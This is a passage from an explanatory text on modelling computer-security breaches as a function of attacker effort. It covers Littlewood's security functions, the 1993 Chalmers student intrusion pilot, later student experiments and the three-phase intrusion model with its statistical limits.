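The 38% in the example holds for a list of three attacks. But attackers have no fixed usage profile, and an attacker who has failed three times may start looking for an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

If she spends 100 hours looking for a new weakness and has a 10% chance of finding a usable one, $R(e)$ drops from 0.38 to 0.342. The average hazard over those hours is about 0.1% per hour, compared with 50% in the first hour. The curve drops steeply, levels off, then declines slowly over a long stretch, and a further discovery could make it drop steeply again. A tester who stopped after three hours would see the curve level off but could not tell how long it would stay level.

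It is therefore doubtful that the probability of breaching any real system stays below a limit like 38% under unlimited effort, especially if the system is defined as broadly as Littlewood and colleagues defined it. An attacker with unlimited resources could bribe people, plant weaknesses or build a laboratory. Littlewood and colleagues raised the question but did not answer it. Most attackers have a known set of methods and a budget, and for them the limit is realistic enough.

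Eleven years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, again defended using probability for deliberate attacks, but acknowledged that the quality of the estimates would vary widely. Large crowds of recreational vandals produce a lot of data, and forecasts of mass behaviour often succeed in other fields, such as elections. They thought statistical extrapolation would be close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A system's owner can thus get something like a usage profile for the vandals, but has to rely mainly on judgement when estimating the risk from a government.

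### Combining several attackers

If the owner knows that $n$ attackers are at work, he needs a security function with $n$ arguments. Littlewood and colleagues wrote $R_o(e_1, \ldots, e_n)$ for the probability that the system is unbreached when the first attacker has spent $e_1$, the second $e_2$, and so on. The simplest version assumes that attackers are similar and independent, and that each has the same constant hazard $\lambda$:

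$$R_o(e_1, \ldots, e_n) = e^{-\lambda (e_1 + \cdots + e_n)}$$

In this approach, only the total effort matters, so a hundred people who try for an hour each are equivalent to one person who tries for a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues called the approach "very naïve" and its result "not very interesting", but anyone who adds up the hours of a group of testers and reports the total makes the same assumption.

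In the three-attack example, the effect of a second attacker with the same list depends on why attacks succeed or fail. If an attack works whenever the system has a particular flaw, a first attacker who fails with all three has shown that the system has none of the three flaws. Later attackers with the same list will also fail, so the chance of no breach stays at 38% however many try. But success may instead depend on the attacker, for instance on whether she has the skill to carry out the attack. If half of all attackers can make the first attack work, a fifth the second and a twentieth the third, independently, then the chance of no breach is $0.38^2$, or 14%, after two attackers and less than 0.01% after ten.

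The same assumptions determine which way of dividing a given amount of effort among attackers is worst for the owner, one of the questions Littlewood and colleagues raised. The table shows the chance of no breach after six attacker-hours if every attacker works down the same list.

| Division of six attacker-hours | If success depends on the system's flaws | If success depends on each attacker's skill |
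|---|---|---|
| One attacker, six hours | 38% | 38% |
| Two attackers, three hours each | 38% | 14% |
| Three attackers, two hours each | 40% | 6% |
| Six attackers, one hour each | 50% | 2% |

If success depends on flaws, six casual attackers are less of a threat than one persistent attacker, because all six will try the same first idea. If success depends on skill, six casual attackers are by far the worst case. Every row totals six hours, so the owner cannot judge the risk from the total alone.

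Real attackers probably fall between the two columns. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether attackers might all choose from the same fairly small set of attacks. If the set contains twenty attacks and each attacker picks five at random, ten attackers will make fifty attempts but cover only about nineteen different attacks. The first attacker contributes five new attacks and the tenth, on average, fewer than one. An eleventh would add very little unless she tried an attack from outside the set.

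They also wondered about models of mechanical shock, in which a component may fail because damage accumulates or because a single blow exceeds its strength. Attackers' effort might accumulate if they share what they learn, so that a hundred hours of work count the same no matter who does them. But if a system can be breached only by someone who has studied it for at least forty hours, a hundred people who each work alone for an hour will never breach it, while one person might do so within a week or two. The naive formula treats these cases alike.

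Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. It means that $R_o$ stays the same if the attackers swap places, so the owner considers three hours from Alice and one from Bob to be as dangerous as one from Alice and three from Bob. This is reasonable if they are two students about whom he knows nothing, but not if Bob used to administer the system. Exchangeability allows for dependence, since two attackers with the same list are exchangeable even though the second adds nothing. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether owners could assume at least exchangeability.

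### Attackers with different strengths

Some of the theory for dependent attackers already existed, in work on whether different versions of a program fail on the same inputs. It starts from the fact that some cases are harder than others. Suppose two kinds of system are equally common, and a tester fails to get into 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second, or half of all systems. If a second tester has the same strengths and weaknesses, both will fail against 1% of the first kind and 81% of the second, or 41% on average. Multiplying their individual failure rates would give 25%. The joint rate is higher because the first tester's failure suggests that the system is of the harder kind, so the second will probably fail too.

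If the second tester instead has the opposite strengths, failing against 90% of the first kind of system and 10% of the second, the two will both fail against only 9% of the systems of each kind. Each tester is as good on average as before, but the pair does better than if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini gave the general formula for a pair of intrusion detectors that may both miss an attack. It applies equally to two attackers. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are their average chances of failure, then

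$$P(\text{both fail}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their chances of failure against each particular system. The covariance is positive when both find the same systems hard and negative when their difficulties are opposite. In the example it is 0.16 for the similar pair and −0.16 for the opposite pair. The formula assumes that they work independently once the system is given, which fails if one tells the other what she has learned.

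Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved corresponding results for methods of finding faults in programs. Repeating one method never does better than independence would predict, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder for that method to find than others. Two different methods can do better if each is strong where the other is weak. Attackers do something similar, since they also look for faults. Littlewood and Strigini reported an experiment that achieved better results than independence would predict, but cautioned that it was only an experiment. Its data came from a railway signalling application and did not involve attacks.

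The 1993 paper raises the question of whether "forced diversity", the deliberate assignment of different approaches, makes sense for cooperating attackers. In principle it clearly does. Two people with the three-attack list who do not talk to each other may each try all three attacks, which takes six attacker-hours in total. If they divide the list, they finish in three attacker-hours and have three left for something new. Keeping testers apart prevents them from sharing a mistaken assumption, but it also lets them all begin with the same obvious attack. Whoever organises a test has to choose between separating testers and coordinating them, and the choice will affect how much protection a given number of hours appears to show.

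### After the first breach

All these functions describe the next breach, and Littlewood and colleagues specified that it must be the first to use a particular vulnerability. What happens afterwards depends on whether the owner repairs that vulnerability.

If the owner repairs each weakness after an attack exploits it, the process resembles debugging a program. In the three-attack example, closing the first weakness after a breach raises the system's chance of surviving the full list from 38% to 76%. Closing the second, if the system has it, raises the chance to 95%, and closing the third raises it to 100%. The gains shrink from 38 points to 19 and then to 5, as they do when software faults are fixed. These figures assume that every repair works and introduces no new weakness.

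The owner may also leave the vulnerability open, perhaps because the system is not worth the expense of a fix. This case is easy in reliability, because a program with unrepaired faults keeps failing at the same average rate, but harder in security, because an attacker can repeat a breach with much less effort. The first breach may take 100 hours and each repeat ten minutes. If the attacker repeats it nine times, the owner suffers ten breaches in 101.5 hours, or about one every ten hours, an average that describes neither the first breach nor the later ones. Littlewood and colleagues therefore expected breaches to come in clusters, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that intruders may exploit a newly found hole intensively until somebody fixes it.

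*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed all intrusions detected on more than 260,000 machines over almost three years. The time to the next intrusion appeared to shorten with each intrusion a machine had already suffered. Some of this may be a selection effect, since a machine can reach its tenth intrusion within three years only if intrusions come quickly.

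Holm also tested the common assumption that intrusions arrive at a constant average rate. A Pareto distribution, whose hazard falls over time, fitted the time to the first intrusion significantly better than an exponential. This does not show that the hazard falls with effort, because he measured calendar time and nobody knows how much effort attackers spent. A large group of machines can also show a falling hazard even when each machine's own hazard is constant, because the weak ones are breached first and those left are mostly strong ones and ones that few people attack.

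## The 1993 pilot experiment with student attackers

Long before Holm's study, Littlewood and colleagues considered collecting data from real systems in use, as reliability researchers do, but thought it "fraught with difficulty". One obstacle is that organisations do not like to reveal their weaknesses. Jonsson and Janczewski (1997), in *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments*, described a University of Auckland survey of security arrangements at about a hundred local organisations. In 1991, 56% of them replied. When the same group repeated the survey in 1995, about 5% replied, and the researchers gave up the project.

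The alternative was to invite people to attack a system and have them write down what they did. Tomas Olovsson and Erland Jonsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Göteborg tried this in early 1993, together with Sarah Brocklehurst and Bev Littlewood of City University. They believed nobody had done it before. Companies already hired "tiger teams" to attack their systems, but those teams wanted to find vulnerabilities and had no need to behave like typical attackers or record their hours.

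Olovsson and colleagues posed three questions for the pilot, in increasing order of difficulty: whether a single number can express an attacker's effort, how the effort to breach is distributed for one attacker working alone, and how the attacker's reward builds up as she puts in more effort. Their main purpose was to find out whether anyone could run such an experiment and get usable data from it, and they did not expect to answer the questions fully.

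### The system, the students and the rules

The students attacked a system of 22 diskless Sun workstations that shared one file server. It ran a version of Unix in the vendor's recommended configuration, and its ordinary users kept working during the attacks. Olovsson and colleagues feared that nobody would break in, so they picked a system with modest protection. They decided against planting vulnerabilities, which would have led to more breaches but perhaps unrealistic ones.

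The attackers were final-year students on a master's course in computer engineering who also used computers in their spare time, for example as members of the university computer club. Olovsson and colleagues expected them to achieve more breaches than ordinary students would. They also hoped that students with similar backgrounds would have similar expertise, which would let the researchers postpone the question of how to compare one person's hour of effort with another's. Each student had a normal user account and physical access to the workstations, but not to the server. Any estimate from the pilot would therefore have applied to insiders with a password and access to the room, and much less to strangers on the network.

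The system's usual administrator played the owner. He normally looked through the server's error messages only now and then, and hardly ever inspected the workstations because there were too many of them. Olovsson and colleagues asked him to carry on as usual and to stop anything he would normally stop. But if he learned of a weakness by seeing a student use it, he had to write down the change he would have made instead of making it, because a repair would have changed the other students' chances.

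The experimenter was on call around the clock, collected the students' reports, and decided whether they could go ahead with anything that might harm the system. The students could hide their activity from the owner but not from him. They had to work alone, leave one another's accounts untouched, and stay out of other organisations' computers. Attacks that would make the system unavailable to its users were generally forbidden, as was asking for help on the internet, which might have encouraged outsiders to join in. A student who gained full control of the server had to stop and contact the experimenter before continuing.

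Some of these rules also limited what could be learned about effort from the pilot. The students had no money to spend on attacks, so nobody could try bribery, and they paid nothing for equipment the university lent them. The owner could detect students but had no way to punish them. The students therefore did not face the costs and risks that might have influenced a real attacker's choice of method.

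Every student who followed the rules and reported fully would receive a fixed payment, whether or not they broke in. The students with the most points would also win prizes, and points were supposed to reflect what each breach would be worth to an ideal attacker. But Olovsson and colleagues had not worked out a points scheme before the experiment began. They only needed the students to believe that one existed and that it matched rewards in real life.

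The students had to report on their attacks in detail. Before starting, each student described their education, experience, motives and ideas for breaking in. For every attack, they then filled in a form with 29 questions in three parts. In the first part, due before the attack, they stated what they expected to gain, how much effort it would take, and whether the chance of success was very small, small, fair or large. The second part was a time sheet for use during the attack, with separate columns for working time, time logged in and processor time. In the third part, they explained afterwards why they had stopped, what they had gained and which resources they had used. Each breach required another form with eleven questions, so a student who tried three attacks and achieved one breach with each would have had to answer 120 questions. The system also automatically logged every program that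 ran on it, and the experimenter could check these logs against the forms.

### Seven weeks of attacks

The experiment began with a briefing on the evening of 4 February 1993. Olovsson and colleagues hoped each student would work for three to five days over two to four weeks, but they announced no end date. They thought the students might behave differently just before a deadline, when deciding how to use the time left. By 5 March the students were doing so little that the experimenter set a deadline of 26 March, hoping to get them working again.

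Of the 22 people at the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report. Together they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. The logs recorded more than 73,000 programs run by the attackers, about 9% of all programs run on the system during the experiment. Most were automatic steps in password guessing and searches, so the count is a poor measure of how hard anyone worked.

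The number of reports is not very informative either. Some students who took over a workstation and used it to take over the server reported one attack and one breach, while others reported two of each. One student described several unrelated methods on a single form, and some students announced an attack and never mentioned it again.

About two thirds of the methods were standard ones, which the students seem to have known beforehand or for which software already existed. They were of three kinds:

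| Kind of attack | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control of a workstation within physical reach | 9 students | All 9 succeeded, and 7 went on to control the server |
| Guessing passwords with publicly available software | 6 students | 4 reported success, with 52 passwords in all, many of them repeats |
| Recording what other users typed | 4 reported attacks | One succeeded and collected 28 passwords, including the owner's |

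The remaining attacks were more inventive, though several began with ideas from textbooks. Two students prepared programs to trick another user into giving them access. One program was still in place, with no victim yet, when the experiment ended, and the other student showed that the trick worked but never caught anyone. Others searched for files they should not have been able to change, and one found a way to see other users' screens.

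All nine attempts succeeded through the same weakness, so they provide little more evidence about the system than one success would. They could still have shown how long different people need to exploit a known weakness if the students had recorded their time consistently.

The early rush of reports also has more than one explanation. Littlewood and colleagues had expected attackers to try their best ideas first, so that the chance of a breach per hour of work would fall as they worked longer. A burst of breaches followed by a quiet month fits that expectation. But the students also lost interest, and fewer hours of work would produce fewer breaches even if the chance per hour stayed the same. Only a record of how many hours the students had worked before each breach could separate these explanations.

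The system's owner knew about the experiment but barely noticed it. His only definite response to an attacker was to restore the main administrative password after a student had changed it. He also shut the system down a few times because it was overloaded, sometimes while dealing with a password-guessing program. Another of his changes made one method of attack much harder, though he had not intended it as a defence. If he had judged the system's security by the breaches he saw, he would have been far too optimistic.

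### Why the hours did not add up

The simplest problem was that students left work out of their reports. Some reported the time they spent planning an attack, while others counted only their time on the system. Olovsson and colleagues found clear signs that some students underestimated their working time and that a substantial amount of thinking and general searching went unreported. Many students filled in the time sheet long after the attack and probably guessed. Others forgot the dates or the units, or left the processor time blank with a note that the experimenter could look it up in his logs.

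Errors of this kind can be large. Suppose one student reads manuals for three hours and then takes over a workstation in ten minutes, while another already knows the method and takes over a workstation in the same time. The mean effort to breach is ten minutes if both report only their time at the machine, but 100 minutes if the first student includes the reading. In the pilot, at least one student knew that the most common method existed but had to look up how to carry it out, and spent much longer on it than most of the others, who walked up to a workstation and tried it.

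Even the 100 minutes would leave out any time the second student had spent learning the method before the experiment. The background forms were meant to account for such earlier learning, and they showed that some students started out knowing quite a lot about attacking the system while others had few ideas or none. Olovsson and colleagues saw no way to turn these descriptions into a number, and they did not try to collect data on ability, which may differ between students with identical experience.

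Students often ran several attacks at once, which made effort even harder to measure because they could not say how much time belonged to each. For example, a student who searched files for four hours while a password-guessing program ran in another window could count the four hours towards the search, count them towards both attacks, or split them between the two. Students who did the same work could therefore report different amounts of effort.

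Machine time raises a harder question. One password-guessing run took about 24 hours on all 22 workstations at once and found seven passwords. The rules forbade parallel runs because of the load they would put on the system. If the student spent an hour setting it up, which is only a guess, the cost of each password could be any of these:

| Measure of effort | Total | Per password |
|---|---|---|
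| The student's working time | 1 hour (assumed) | 9 minutes |
| Elapsed time | 24 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Machine time | 528 hours | 75 hours |

The same guesses would have taken 22 days on a single workstation, with no more work for the student. Adding the columns for human and machine time would be meaningless without a way to convert one into the other. Prices might provide a conversion for attackers who have to rent their machines, but the students used the university's for free.

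Olovsson and colleagues could recover some of the missing machine time from the logs, but only for programs that ran on the target system. They had therefore asked the students to work there as much as possible. Many commands still ran on other computers, which the logs did not cover.

The students' hours also leave out the work that went into borrowed software. The students could download a password-guessing program that someone else had spent a long time writing, and they only had to learn how to use it. The program author's work improved their chances of success but does not appear on any time sheet. Dividing that work among everyone who uses the program is as hard as dividing an attacker's study among her targets. The same is true of books, documentation and advice from friends.

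The last kind of attack lies dormant until another user does something that sets it off. The attacker may spend an hour preparing it and then wait, so whether it succeeds depends on how other people use the system. Suppose that each login by another user has a 2% chance of triggering the attack. For the same attacker effort, the chance of a breach is about 87% on a day with 100 logins and about 10% on a holiday with five. Olovsson and colleagues suggested that a measure for such attacks might have to include the normal operation of the system. Software reliability is also measured over ordinary use.

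Better forms could fix some of these problems, such as missing dates and unreported planning. The others would remain even with perfect records, because they concern how to combine a person's hours, a machine's hours, other people's software and other users' activity into one quantity. Olovsson and colleagues drew the same distinction and thought that basic recording had to improve before anyone could work out how to combine them. The pilot therefore did not answer its first question, and without a measure of effort it could not answer its second, about the distribution of effort to breach.

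### What counted as a breach, and what it was worth

Olovsson and colleagues meant "breach" to cover any event that brought the attacker some reward, but the students mostly used it only for events that mattered a lot to them. One wrote that "to me a breach is the root prompt", which shows that an attacker has full control of a Unix machine. Others described real gains on the attack form, such as control of one workstation, and never filled in a breach form. The students complained that the two forms asked the same things twice, but the repetition preserved much of the data on rewards.

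A model of reward needs an amount for each gain, but even a complete list of gains would only have given a partial ranking. Every student who wanted the server valued it above a single workstation, and most would presumably have preferred ten ordinary users' passwords to one. But it is unclear whether ten ordinary passwords are worth more than the owner's password, or whether control of one workstation is worth more than a handful of passwords.

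Passwords can be counted, but the count did not help much in measuring what an attacker had gained. Olovsson and colleagues thought that after some point, more passwords would bring an attacker no further gain. One student collected 28 passwords, including the owner's, and the other 27 may have added very little.

It was also unclear when a reward arrived. A student who takes over a workstation gains something at a definite moment, usually the end of the attack. But a password-guessing program may find a password at three in the morning that the student does not see until the afternoon. Olovsson and colleagues leaned towards the time when the student sees the password, because the reward is the attacker's own and she does not know about it until then. With that choice, any work she does in between comes before the reward.

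The students also valued the same success differently. Some enjoyed being able to do damage, some cared most about learning, and some liked having done something clever. A scale that fitted one student would therefore not fit another.

The experiment mostly left out the negative side of reward. The students answered questions about how much harm they could have done and whether a real owner would have caught them, but they were not allowed to do the harm, and getting caught had no consequences. Olovsson and colleagues noted that such questions show what students could do but give little idea of what they would do. Fear of detection might lead a real attacker to choose a slow, quiet method over a quick, conspicuous one, which would change the effort to breach as well as the reward.

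The plan was also to track the students' beliefs, which the attacker's own security function is meant to express. Most students did not want to fill in a form before an attack and did it afterwards, when they already knew the result. This lost a useful record of their expectations, which were often wrong. Many were surprised that a method had worked, even a well-known one, and some found weaknesses they had not been looking for. Answers given on time would still have been imprecise, because the form offered only four words to choose from, and a "fair" chance might mean 30% to one student and 60% to another.

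### Students who stopped once they had succeeded

Very few students tried more methods after one or two breaches. Many saw no point in continuing once they controlled the server, and some were disappointed that it had been so easy. The experimenter's encouraging emails had little effect. Only six students, the most productive ones, came to the final meeting, so nobody learned why the others had done so little. Most of the six said that they had worked out of interest and that the points and the prize had not influenced them.

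Olovsson and colleagues recognised that the students were probably behaving realistically. An attacker who has what she wants has no reason to look for another way in, and someone without any ideas will not start. But this behaviour gives a researcher very little data. Suppose a system has three weaknesses, which take about one, ten and a hundred hours to find. If thirteen students all find the first and stop, the experiment yields thirteen estimates of the effort needed to find the first weakness and none for the other two. The owner will presumably fix the first weakness after hearing about it, and will then want to know about the second.

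To learn about a second way into the system, students have to carry on as though the first did not exist. Olovsson and colleagues described this as simulating repairs, or as studying several systems with different levels of protection instead of one. This is reasonable to study, but the experimenter then partly determines how the attackers behave. A real attacker who found the easy way closed might look for another system instead.

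Early stopping only partly explains the pilot's failure to measure effort. An attacker's first breach is a valid observation even if she stops there. An attacker who gives up after twenty hours also provides one, because her effort to breach must be more than twenty hours. The pilot would have produced a small but useful set of such observations if the time sheets had been reliable.

### Proposed remedies

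Each remedy for the lack of motivation had a drawback. A better protected system would be more challenging and give more data on when attackers abandon an attempt. But it would also lead to fewer breaches, and some students might find it too hard to take part at all.

Olovsson and colleagues also considered starting with a weak system and repairing each vulnerability for the student who had found it. They thought this design was probably ideal but almost certainly too difficult. A repair to a shared system affects everyone, so the students would have to attack one at a time. Thirteen students working three to five days each would occupy the system for 39 to 65 working days, and the owner and the experimenter would have to make repairs throughout.

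The students wanted to work in small groups. They said this would be closer to real life, let them exchange ideas, and make better use of their time. One student had already received help despite the rules, and comments on the forms suggested that others had picked up ideas from one another. Olovsson and colleagues agreed that groups of two or three might help students persist. However, thirteen attackers would make only about five groups, and results for groups might not apply to individuals. Students who chose their own partners might sort themselves by ability, and it was unclear how the experimenter should divide them instead.

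Larger prizes might tempt students to cheat, and small ones had already failed. Paying every student for each success would at least keep students from giving up when they thought someone else had won. But the researchers would then have to decide what each kind of breach was worth, which was one of the things the experiment had failed to find out.

To improve the records, Olovsson and colleagues proposed replacing the two forms with one short form that left out the word "breach" and the questions about beliefs before an attack. Dropping those questions would make reporting easier but would mean giving up on observing the attacker's own security function. The researchers also suggested a program that students would run to record activities as they happened, including planning and work away from the computer. It could keep time automatically and ask different questions about different kinds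 of attack. This would help with hours that students forgot to record and attacks they ran in parallel, though students would still have to enter ideas that came to them away from the computer.

Finally, they wanted to test better protected systems and more expert attackers, which mattered more to the security community. They thought that models built on weak systems and less expert attackers might also apply to these. The pilot does not support this idea, because its most common breach used a known shortcut that a well-protected system would not have.

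Olovsson and colleagues judged that the pilot went much better than they had expected, because more than a dozen people had made real attacks and many had succeeded. Jonsson's 1996 doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, later cited the pilot and a second experiment as proof that researchers can gather intrusion data in this way. The pilot alone is enough to support that claim for data on breaches, but support for the claim about effort data depends on whether the second experiment recorded time more accurately.

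## Later student experiments and the three-phase model

The pilot's organisers had looked for students who already knew computers well, because they wanted breaches, but for later trials the researchers at Chalmers chose beginners. By 1997 the trials had become an undergraduate project, which Jonsson and Janczewski included in their survey of security teaching. The students started with no special knowledge of security, and many knew little about the system they would attack. They had about four weeks to break in as often as they could, and had to report how they did it and how much effort it took. A supervisor checked that they stayed within the law and did not disturb other users.

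For research reasons, the project had no fixed time limit, but the organisers expected each student to spend 40 to 80 hours on it. An interested and skilful student might write new attack programs, while another might only find and run existing ones.

Guard, Crossland and colleagues (2004), in *Developing an empirical study of how qualified subjects might be selected*, planned a larger repeat of the Chalmers work and described the method of its best-known experiment, in which twenty-four students attacked in twelve pairs. The Chalmers researchers wanted "normal" users, so that they could follow an intrusion from its beginning and see how well a system withstands the people who use it every day. The researchers thought professional crackers already knew most of the weaknesses and would only have shown where this particular system needed improvement. The researchers hoped for at least a crude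 mean time to breach, which would help owners and users decide what information to keep on the system.

If beginners need ten hours on average to breach a system, a professional presumably needs fewer, so the beginners' average is at best an upper limit on the protection against anyone more skilled. Beginners also produce less data. Guard and colleagues noted that some students took a very long time to make a first breach and others never made one.

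### The PC network

In another trial, undergraduates attacked a network of personal computers connected to a Novell NetWare 3.12 file server. They too had little security expertise, and they knew hardly anything about the system. Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, who reported the trial in *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* (1996), wanted to develop a method for such experiments that would work on other kinds of computer system, and to find out whether a secure server could make up for insecure desktop machines.

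Gustafson and colleagues had expected the students to plant Trojan horses on the desktop machines to deceive other users as they logged in, but not to find as many serious vulnerabilities as they did. Novell had clearly put more work into protecting the server than the machines connected to it, and the researchers concluded that no security feature elsewhere in the system could compensate for the weak machines.

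This matters for any measure of effort because attackers choose where to attack. Suppose that breaking into the server directly takes 1,000 hours on average, and getting in through a desktop machine takes five. If the manufacturer improves the server until a direct attack takes 10,000 hours, anyone who can reach a desktop machine can still breach the server in about five hours. An effort figure for one component is therefore a poor guide to the security of the whole system, unless that component is the easiest way in.

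Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *On the modelling of preventive security*, compiled and classified everything the students had reported in this trial and discussed whether it could support a quantitative model. The word "preventive" in the title reflects a distinction made throughout the Chalmers work.

### Preventive and behavioural security

Security specialists usually divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *Security in a Dependability Perspective*, Jonsson and Olovsson thought that these three mix two different things. Availability and confidentiality both describe the system's behaviour, the first towards people who are entitled to use it and the second towards people who are not, to whom it should give nothing. Integrity, on their account, describes how well the system resists people who try to change or destroy what is in it.

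Behavioural security is the system's output as its users and others see it, while preventive security is the system's ability to keep out harmful influence. Jonsson and Olovsson proposed using the word "security" only for preventive security. They saw attacker effort as a measure of it, since a breach takes more effort on average when prevention is better.

A Trojan horse can defeat preventive security without changing the service users see. In *An Integrated Framework for Security and Dependability*, a later paper in which he renamed preventive security "protective", Jonsson pointed out that prevention has failed as soon as someone plants the program. But the program may lie dormant forever. If it does become active and interrupts the service, users may be unable to tell the interruption from an ordinary hardware fault.

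For example, suppose that attackers need 50 hours on average to plant such a program at either of two hospitals, and that once planted it has a 1% chance of becoming active on any given day. One hospital finds and removes it after ten days, the other after a year. The chance that it becomes active before it is removed is about 10% at the first hospital and 97% at the second. Because their preventive security is the same, an experiment that counts attackers' hours would give both the same score, even though patients at the second face a much higher risk.

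The distinction also changes the meaning of a breach. In the 1993 proposal, a breach is the counterpart of a failure. Jonsson and Olovsson treated it as an intentional fault, which leaves the system in a wrong state or creates a new weakness and may or may not lead to a failure later. Sometimes the breach and the failure happen together, as when someone overhears a message. The distinction hardly mattered in the student trials, because the students reported a breach when they got in, regardless of what it might have led to. But a system's owner cannot forecast harm from the effort needed for a breach without knowing what happens afterward.

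Jonsson thought existing reliability methods could measure behaviour. Measures of prevention were much less developed, and he suggested getting them from campaigns in which people attack a system while researchers collect as much data as possible.

### Three phases of an attack

The best-known result of the Chalmers work came from one such campaign, against a distributed computer system. In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) drew on that experiment and their experience with similar ones to hypothesize that a typical attack has a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase.

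In the learning phase the attacker is still finding her way around. The chance of a breach is small, and any breach is more a matter of luck than of deliberate action. In the standard attack phase she can use methods that other people have already worked out, and her chance is considerably higher. When she has used those up, she has to think of something new, and in this innovative phase the chance falls again.

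Littlewood and colleagues had expected the hazard to rise as attackers learned and fall as they ran out of their best ideas, and thought the two effects might cancel out. In the three-phase model, learning acts mostly at the start of an attack and the loss of ideas mostly at the end. The hazard might be steady in between, and the experiment's main finding concerns this middle phase.

Jonsson and Olovsson reported that the breaches in the standard attack phase were statistically equivalent. Roughly, this means that as far as the data could show, the fifth breach was no harder to achieve than the second, so an analyst can treat all the times between breaches as one sample. In *Security intrusion process* (1997), they wrote that these times "seem" to follow an exponential distribution. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), they wrote a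 little more firmly that the data indicated it.

If the finding is right, the hazard in this phase is constant. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability modelling might apply to security.

A constant hazard is a little surprising here. If a system had six weaknesses that standard methods could exploit, and an attacker looked for all six at once with the same chance per hour of finding each, only one would be left after the fifth breach. The hazard would then be a sixth of its starting value, and the wait for the last breach would average six times the wait for the first. The constant hazard suggests instead that the students took up one method after another, each needing about the same work. It is also possible that the waits did lengthen but the sample was too small to show it.

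### How much the exponential result can bear

The finding applies only to the standard phase, which is partly defined by successful breaches. Suppose that a pair achieves breaches after 20, 23, 25, 30 and 33 hours, then works until hour 70 without another. If an analyst starts the standard phase at the first breach and ends it at the last, the gaps between breaches are 3, 2, 5 and 3 hours, with a mean of 3.25. Over all 70 hours, the pair averaged one breach per 14 hours. The analyst has assigned the last 37 hours to the innovative phase, so they do not affect the mean or shape of the distribution of gaps.

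Moving long gaps out of a sample in this way makes the rest look more regular than the whole attack was. Setting the phase boundaries by something other than breaches, such as the kind of method the students reported using, would be safer. Even then, an owner could not apply the constant rate to a real attacker without knowing when she will enter and leave the phase.

Pooling is another difficulty. With only twelve pairs, researchers can't say much about the distribution of times for any one pair, so the analysis has to combine them. If each pair always took exactly the same time per breach, but those times ranged from ten minutes for the fastest pair to nearly thirteen hours for the slowest, the combined data could still look random. For some choices of the twelve times, five breaches from each pair, taken together, fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about four hours very well.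 Yet no pair's times are random, and once the owner has seen a pair's first breach, he can predict exactly how long its next one will take.

Pooling can also have the opposite effect and make constant hazards look like a falling one. If every pair has a constant hazard, with a mean time between breaches of two hours for half of the pairs and ten hours for the other half, and both halves achieve the same number of breaches, the pooled hazard falls from 0.30 per hour at the start of a gap to 0.11 after ten hours. Pooled data can therefore support or contradict the exponential distribution for reasons unrelated to how any single attacker works.

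This may not matter to an owner who expects a single breach by a stranger. He does not know which attacker he will get, so the pooled distribution describes his uncertainty well enough. It does matter when he wants to predict the next breach by someone who has already succeeded.

According to Guard and colleagues, Jonsson and Olovsson did test one of the conditions their analysis needed, that the process was stationary. Guard and colleagues explained this as meaning that the time between one pair of breaches is independent of the time between another. Statisticians would normally call that independence, and would call a process stationary if its probabilities do not change over time. The test gave no reason to reject the condition, but Jonsson and Olovsson named two alternative explanations whose effects might have been present and too small to detect.

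That is a real possibility with twelve pairs. Perfectly predictable pairs would be easy to spot, because each pair's first and second times would be identical. A milder tendency for fast pairs to stay fast would be harder to see. With twelve pairs, the correlation between first and second times has to exceed roughly 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. Failing to reject a condition on this little evidence is weak support for it. Guard and colleagues thought a sample of twelve pairs too small for any substantial generalisation. They ran their own experiment mainly to learn how to predict which students would do well at authorised attacks on test systems, but they also hoped that a larger sample would reveal these effects, if they existed.

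#### Hours as a measure of effort

The times themselves were hours of work. Guard and colleagues reported that the Chalmers researchers considered several variables and wanted one that fitted the intuitive idea of a breach, made sense in a measure such as mean time to breach, and gave usable results in a model. They chose "group working time", which covers preparation as well as the attack:

$$t_{gw} = t_A + t_B + t_{A+B}$$

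Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the hours each student worked alone, and $t_{A+B}$ are the hours they worked together. Including preparation time improved on the pilot, where some students had left it out.

Guard and colleagues did not specify whether an hour of joint work counts once or twice. Suppose that each student works alone for one hour and then both work together for two. The breach took four hours if joint hours count once, and six if they count for each student. For pairs who always worked together, the choice would change only the scale of the distribution, not its shape. If some pairs split up and others did not, the sample would mix two scales.

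The students also reported their own hours, as in the pilot. Continuous reporting should be more accurate than forms filled in days later, but it cannot show whether an hour of one student's work equals an hour of another's. Guard and colleagues expected that it does not, predicting that students with more training in programming, networks and security, and experience with more operating systems, would break in faster. They planned to have each student work alone for 40 hours while an observer recorded when work started and when each breach happened. They also conceded that time alone was not an ideal measure, since some breaches are harder than others, and would have liked to weight breaches by difficulty. This seems to conflict with the claim that breaches in the standard phase are equivalent, although breaches can differ greatly in technical difficulty and still take similar amounts of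 time.

#### Students who never got in

Statisticians call the result of a pair that gives up without a breach a censored observation. Leaving it out makes the system look weaker than it is. Suppose that ten pairs each achieve a first breach, after five hours on average, and that two pairs stop after 60 hours with nothing. The ten successes alone give a mean of five hours. If the hazard is constant, the proper estimate is the total time that everybody worked divided by the number of breaches:

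$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 2 \times 60}{10} = 17 \text{ hours}$$

Counting the two failures more than triples the figure, to 17 hours. Even that may be too low, because the formula assumes that a pair's decision to stop is unrelated to its chances of success. Students tend to stop when they run out of ideas, and those students would probably have needed more additional time to succeed than the ones who carried on.

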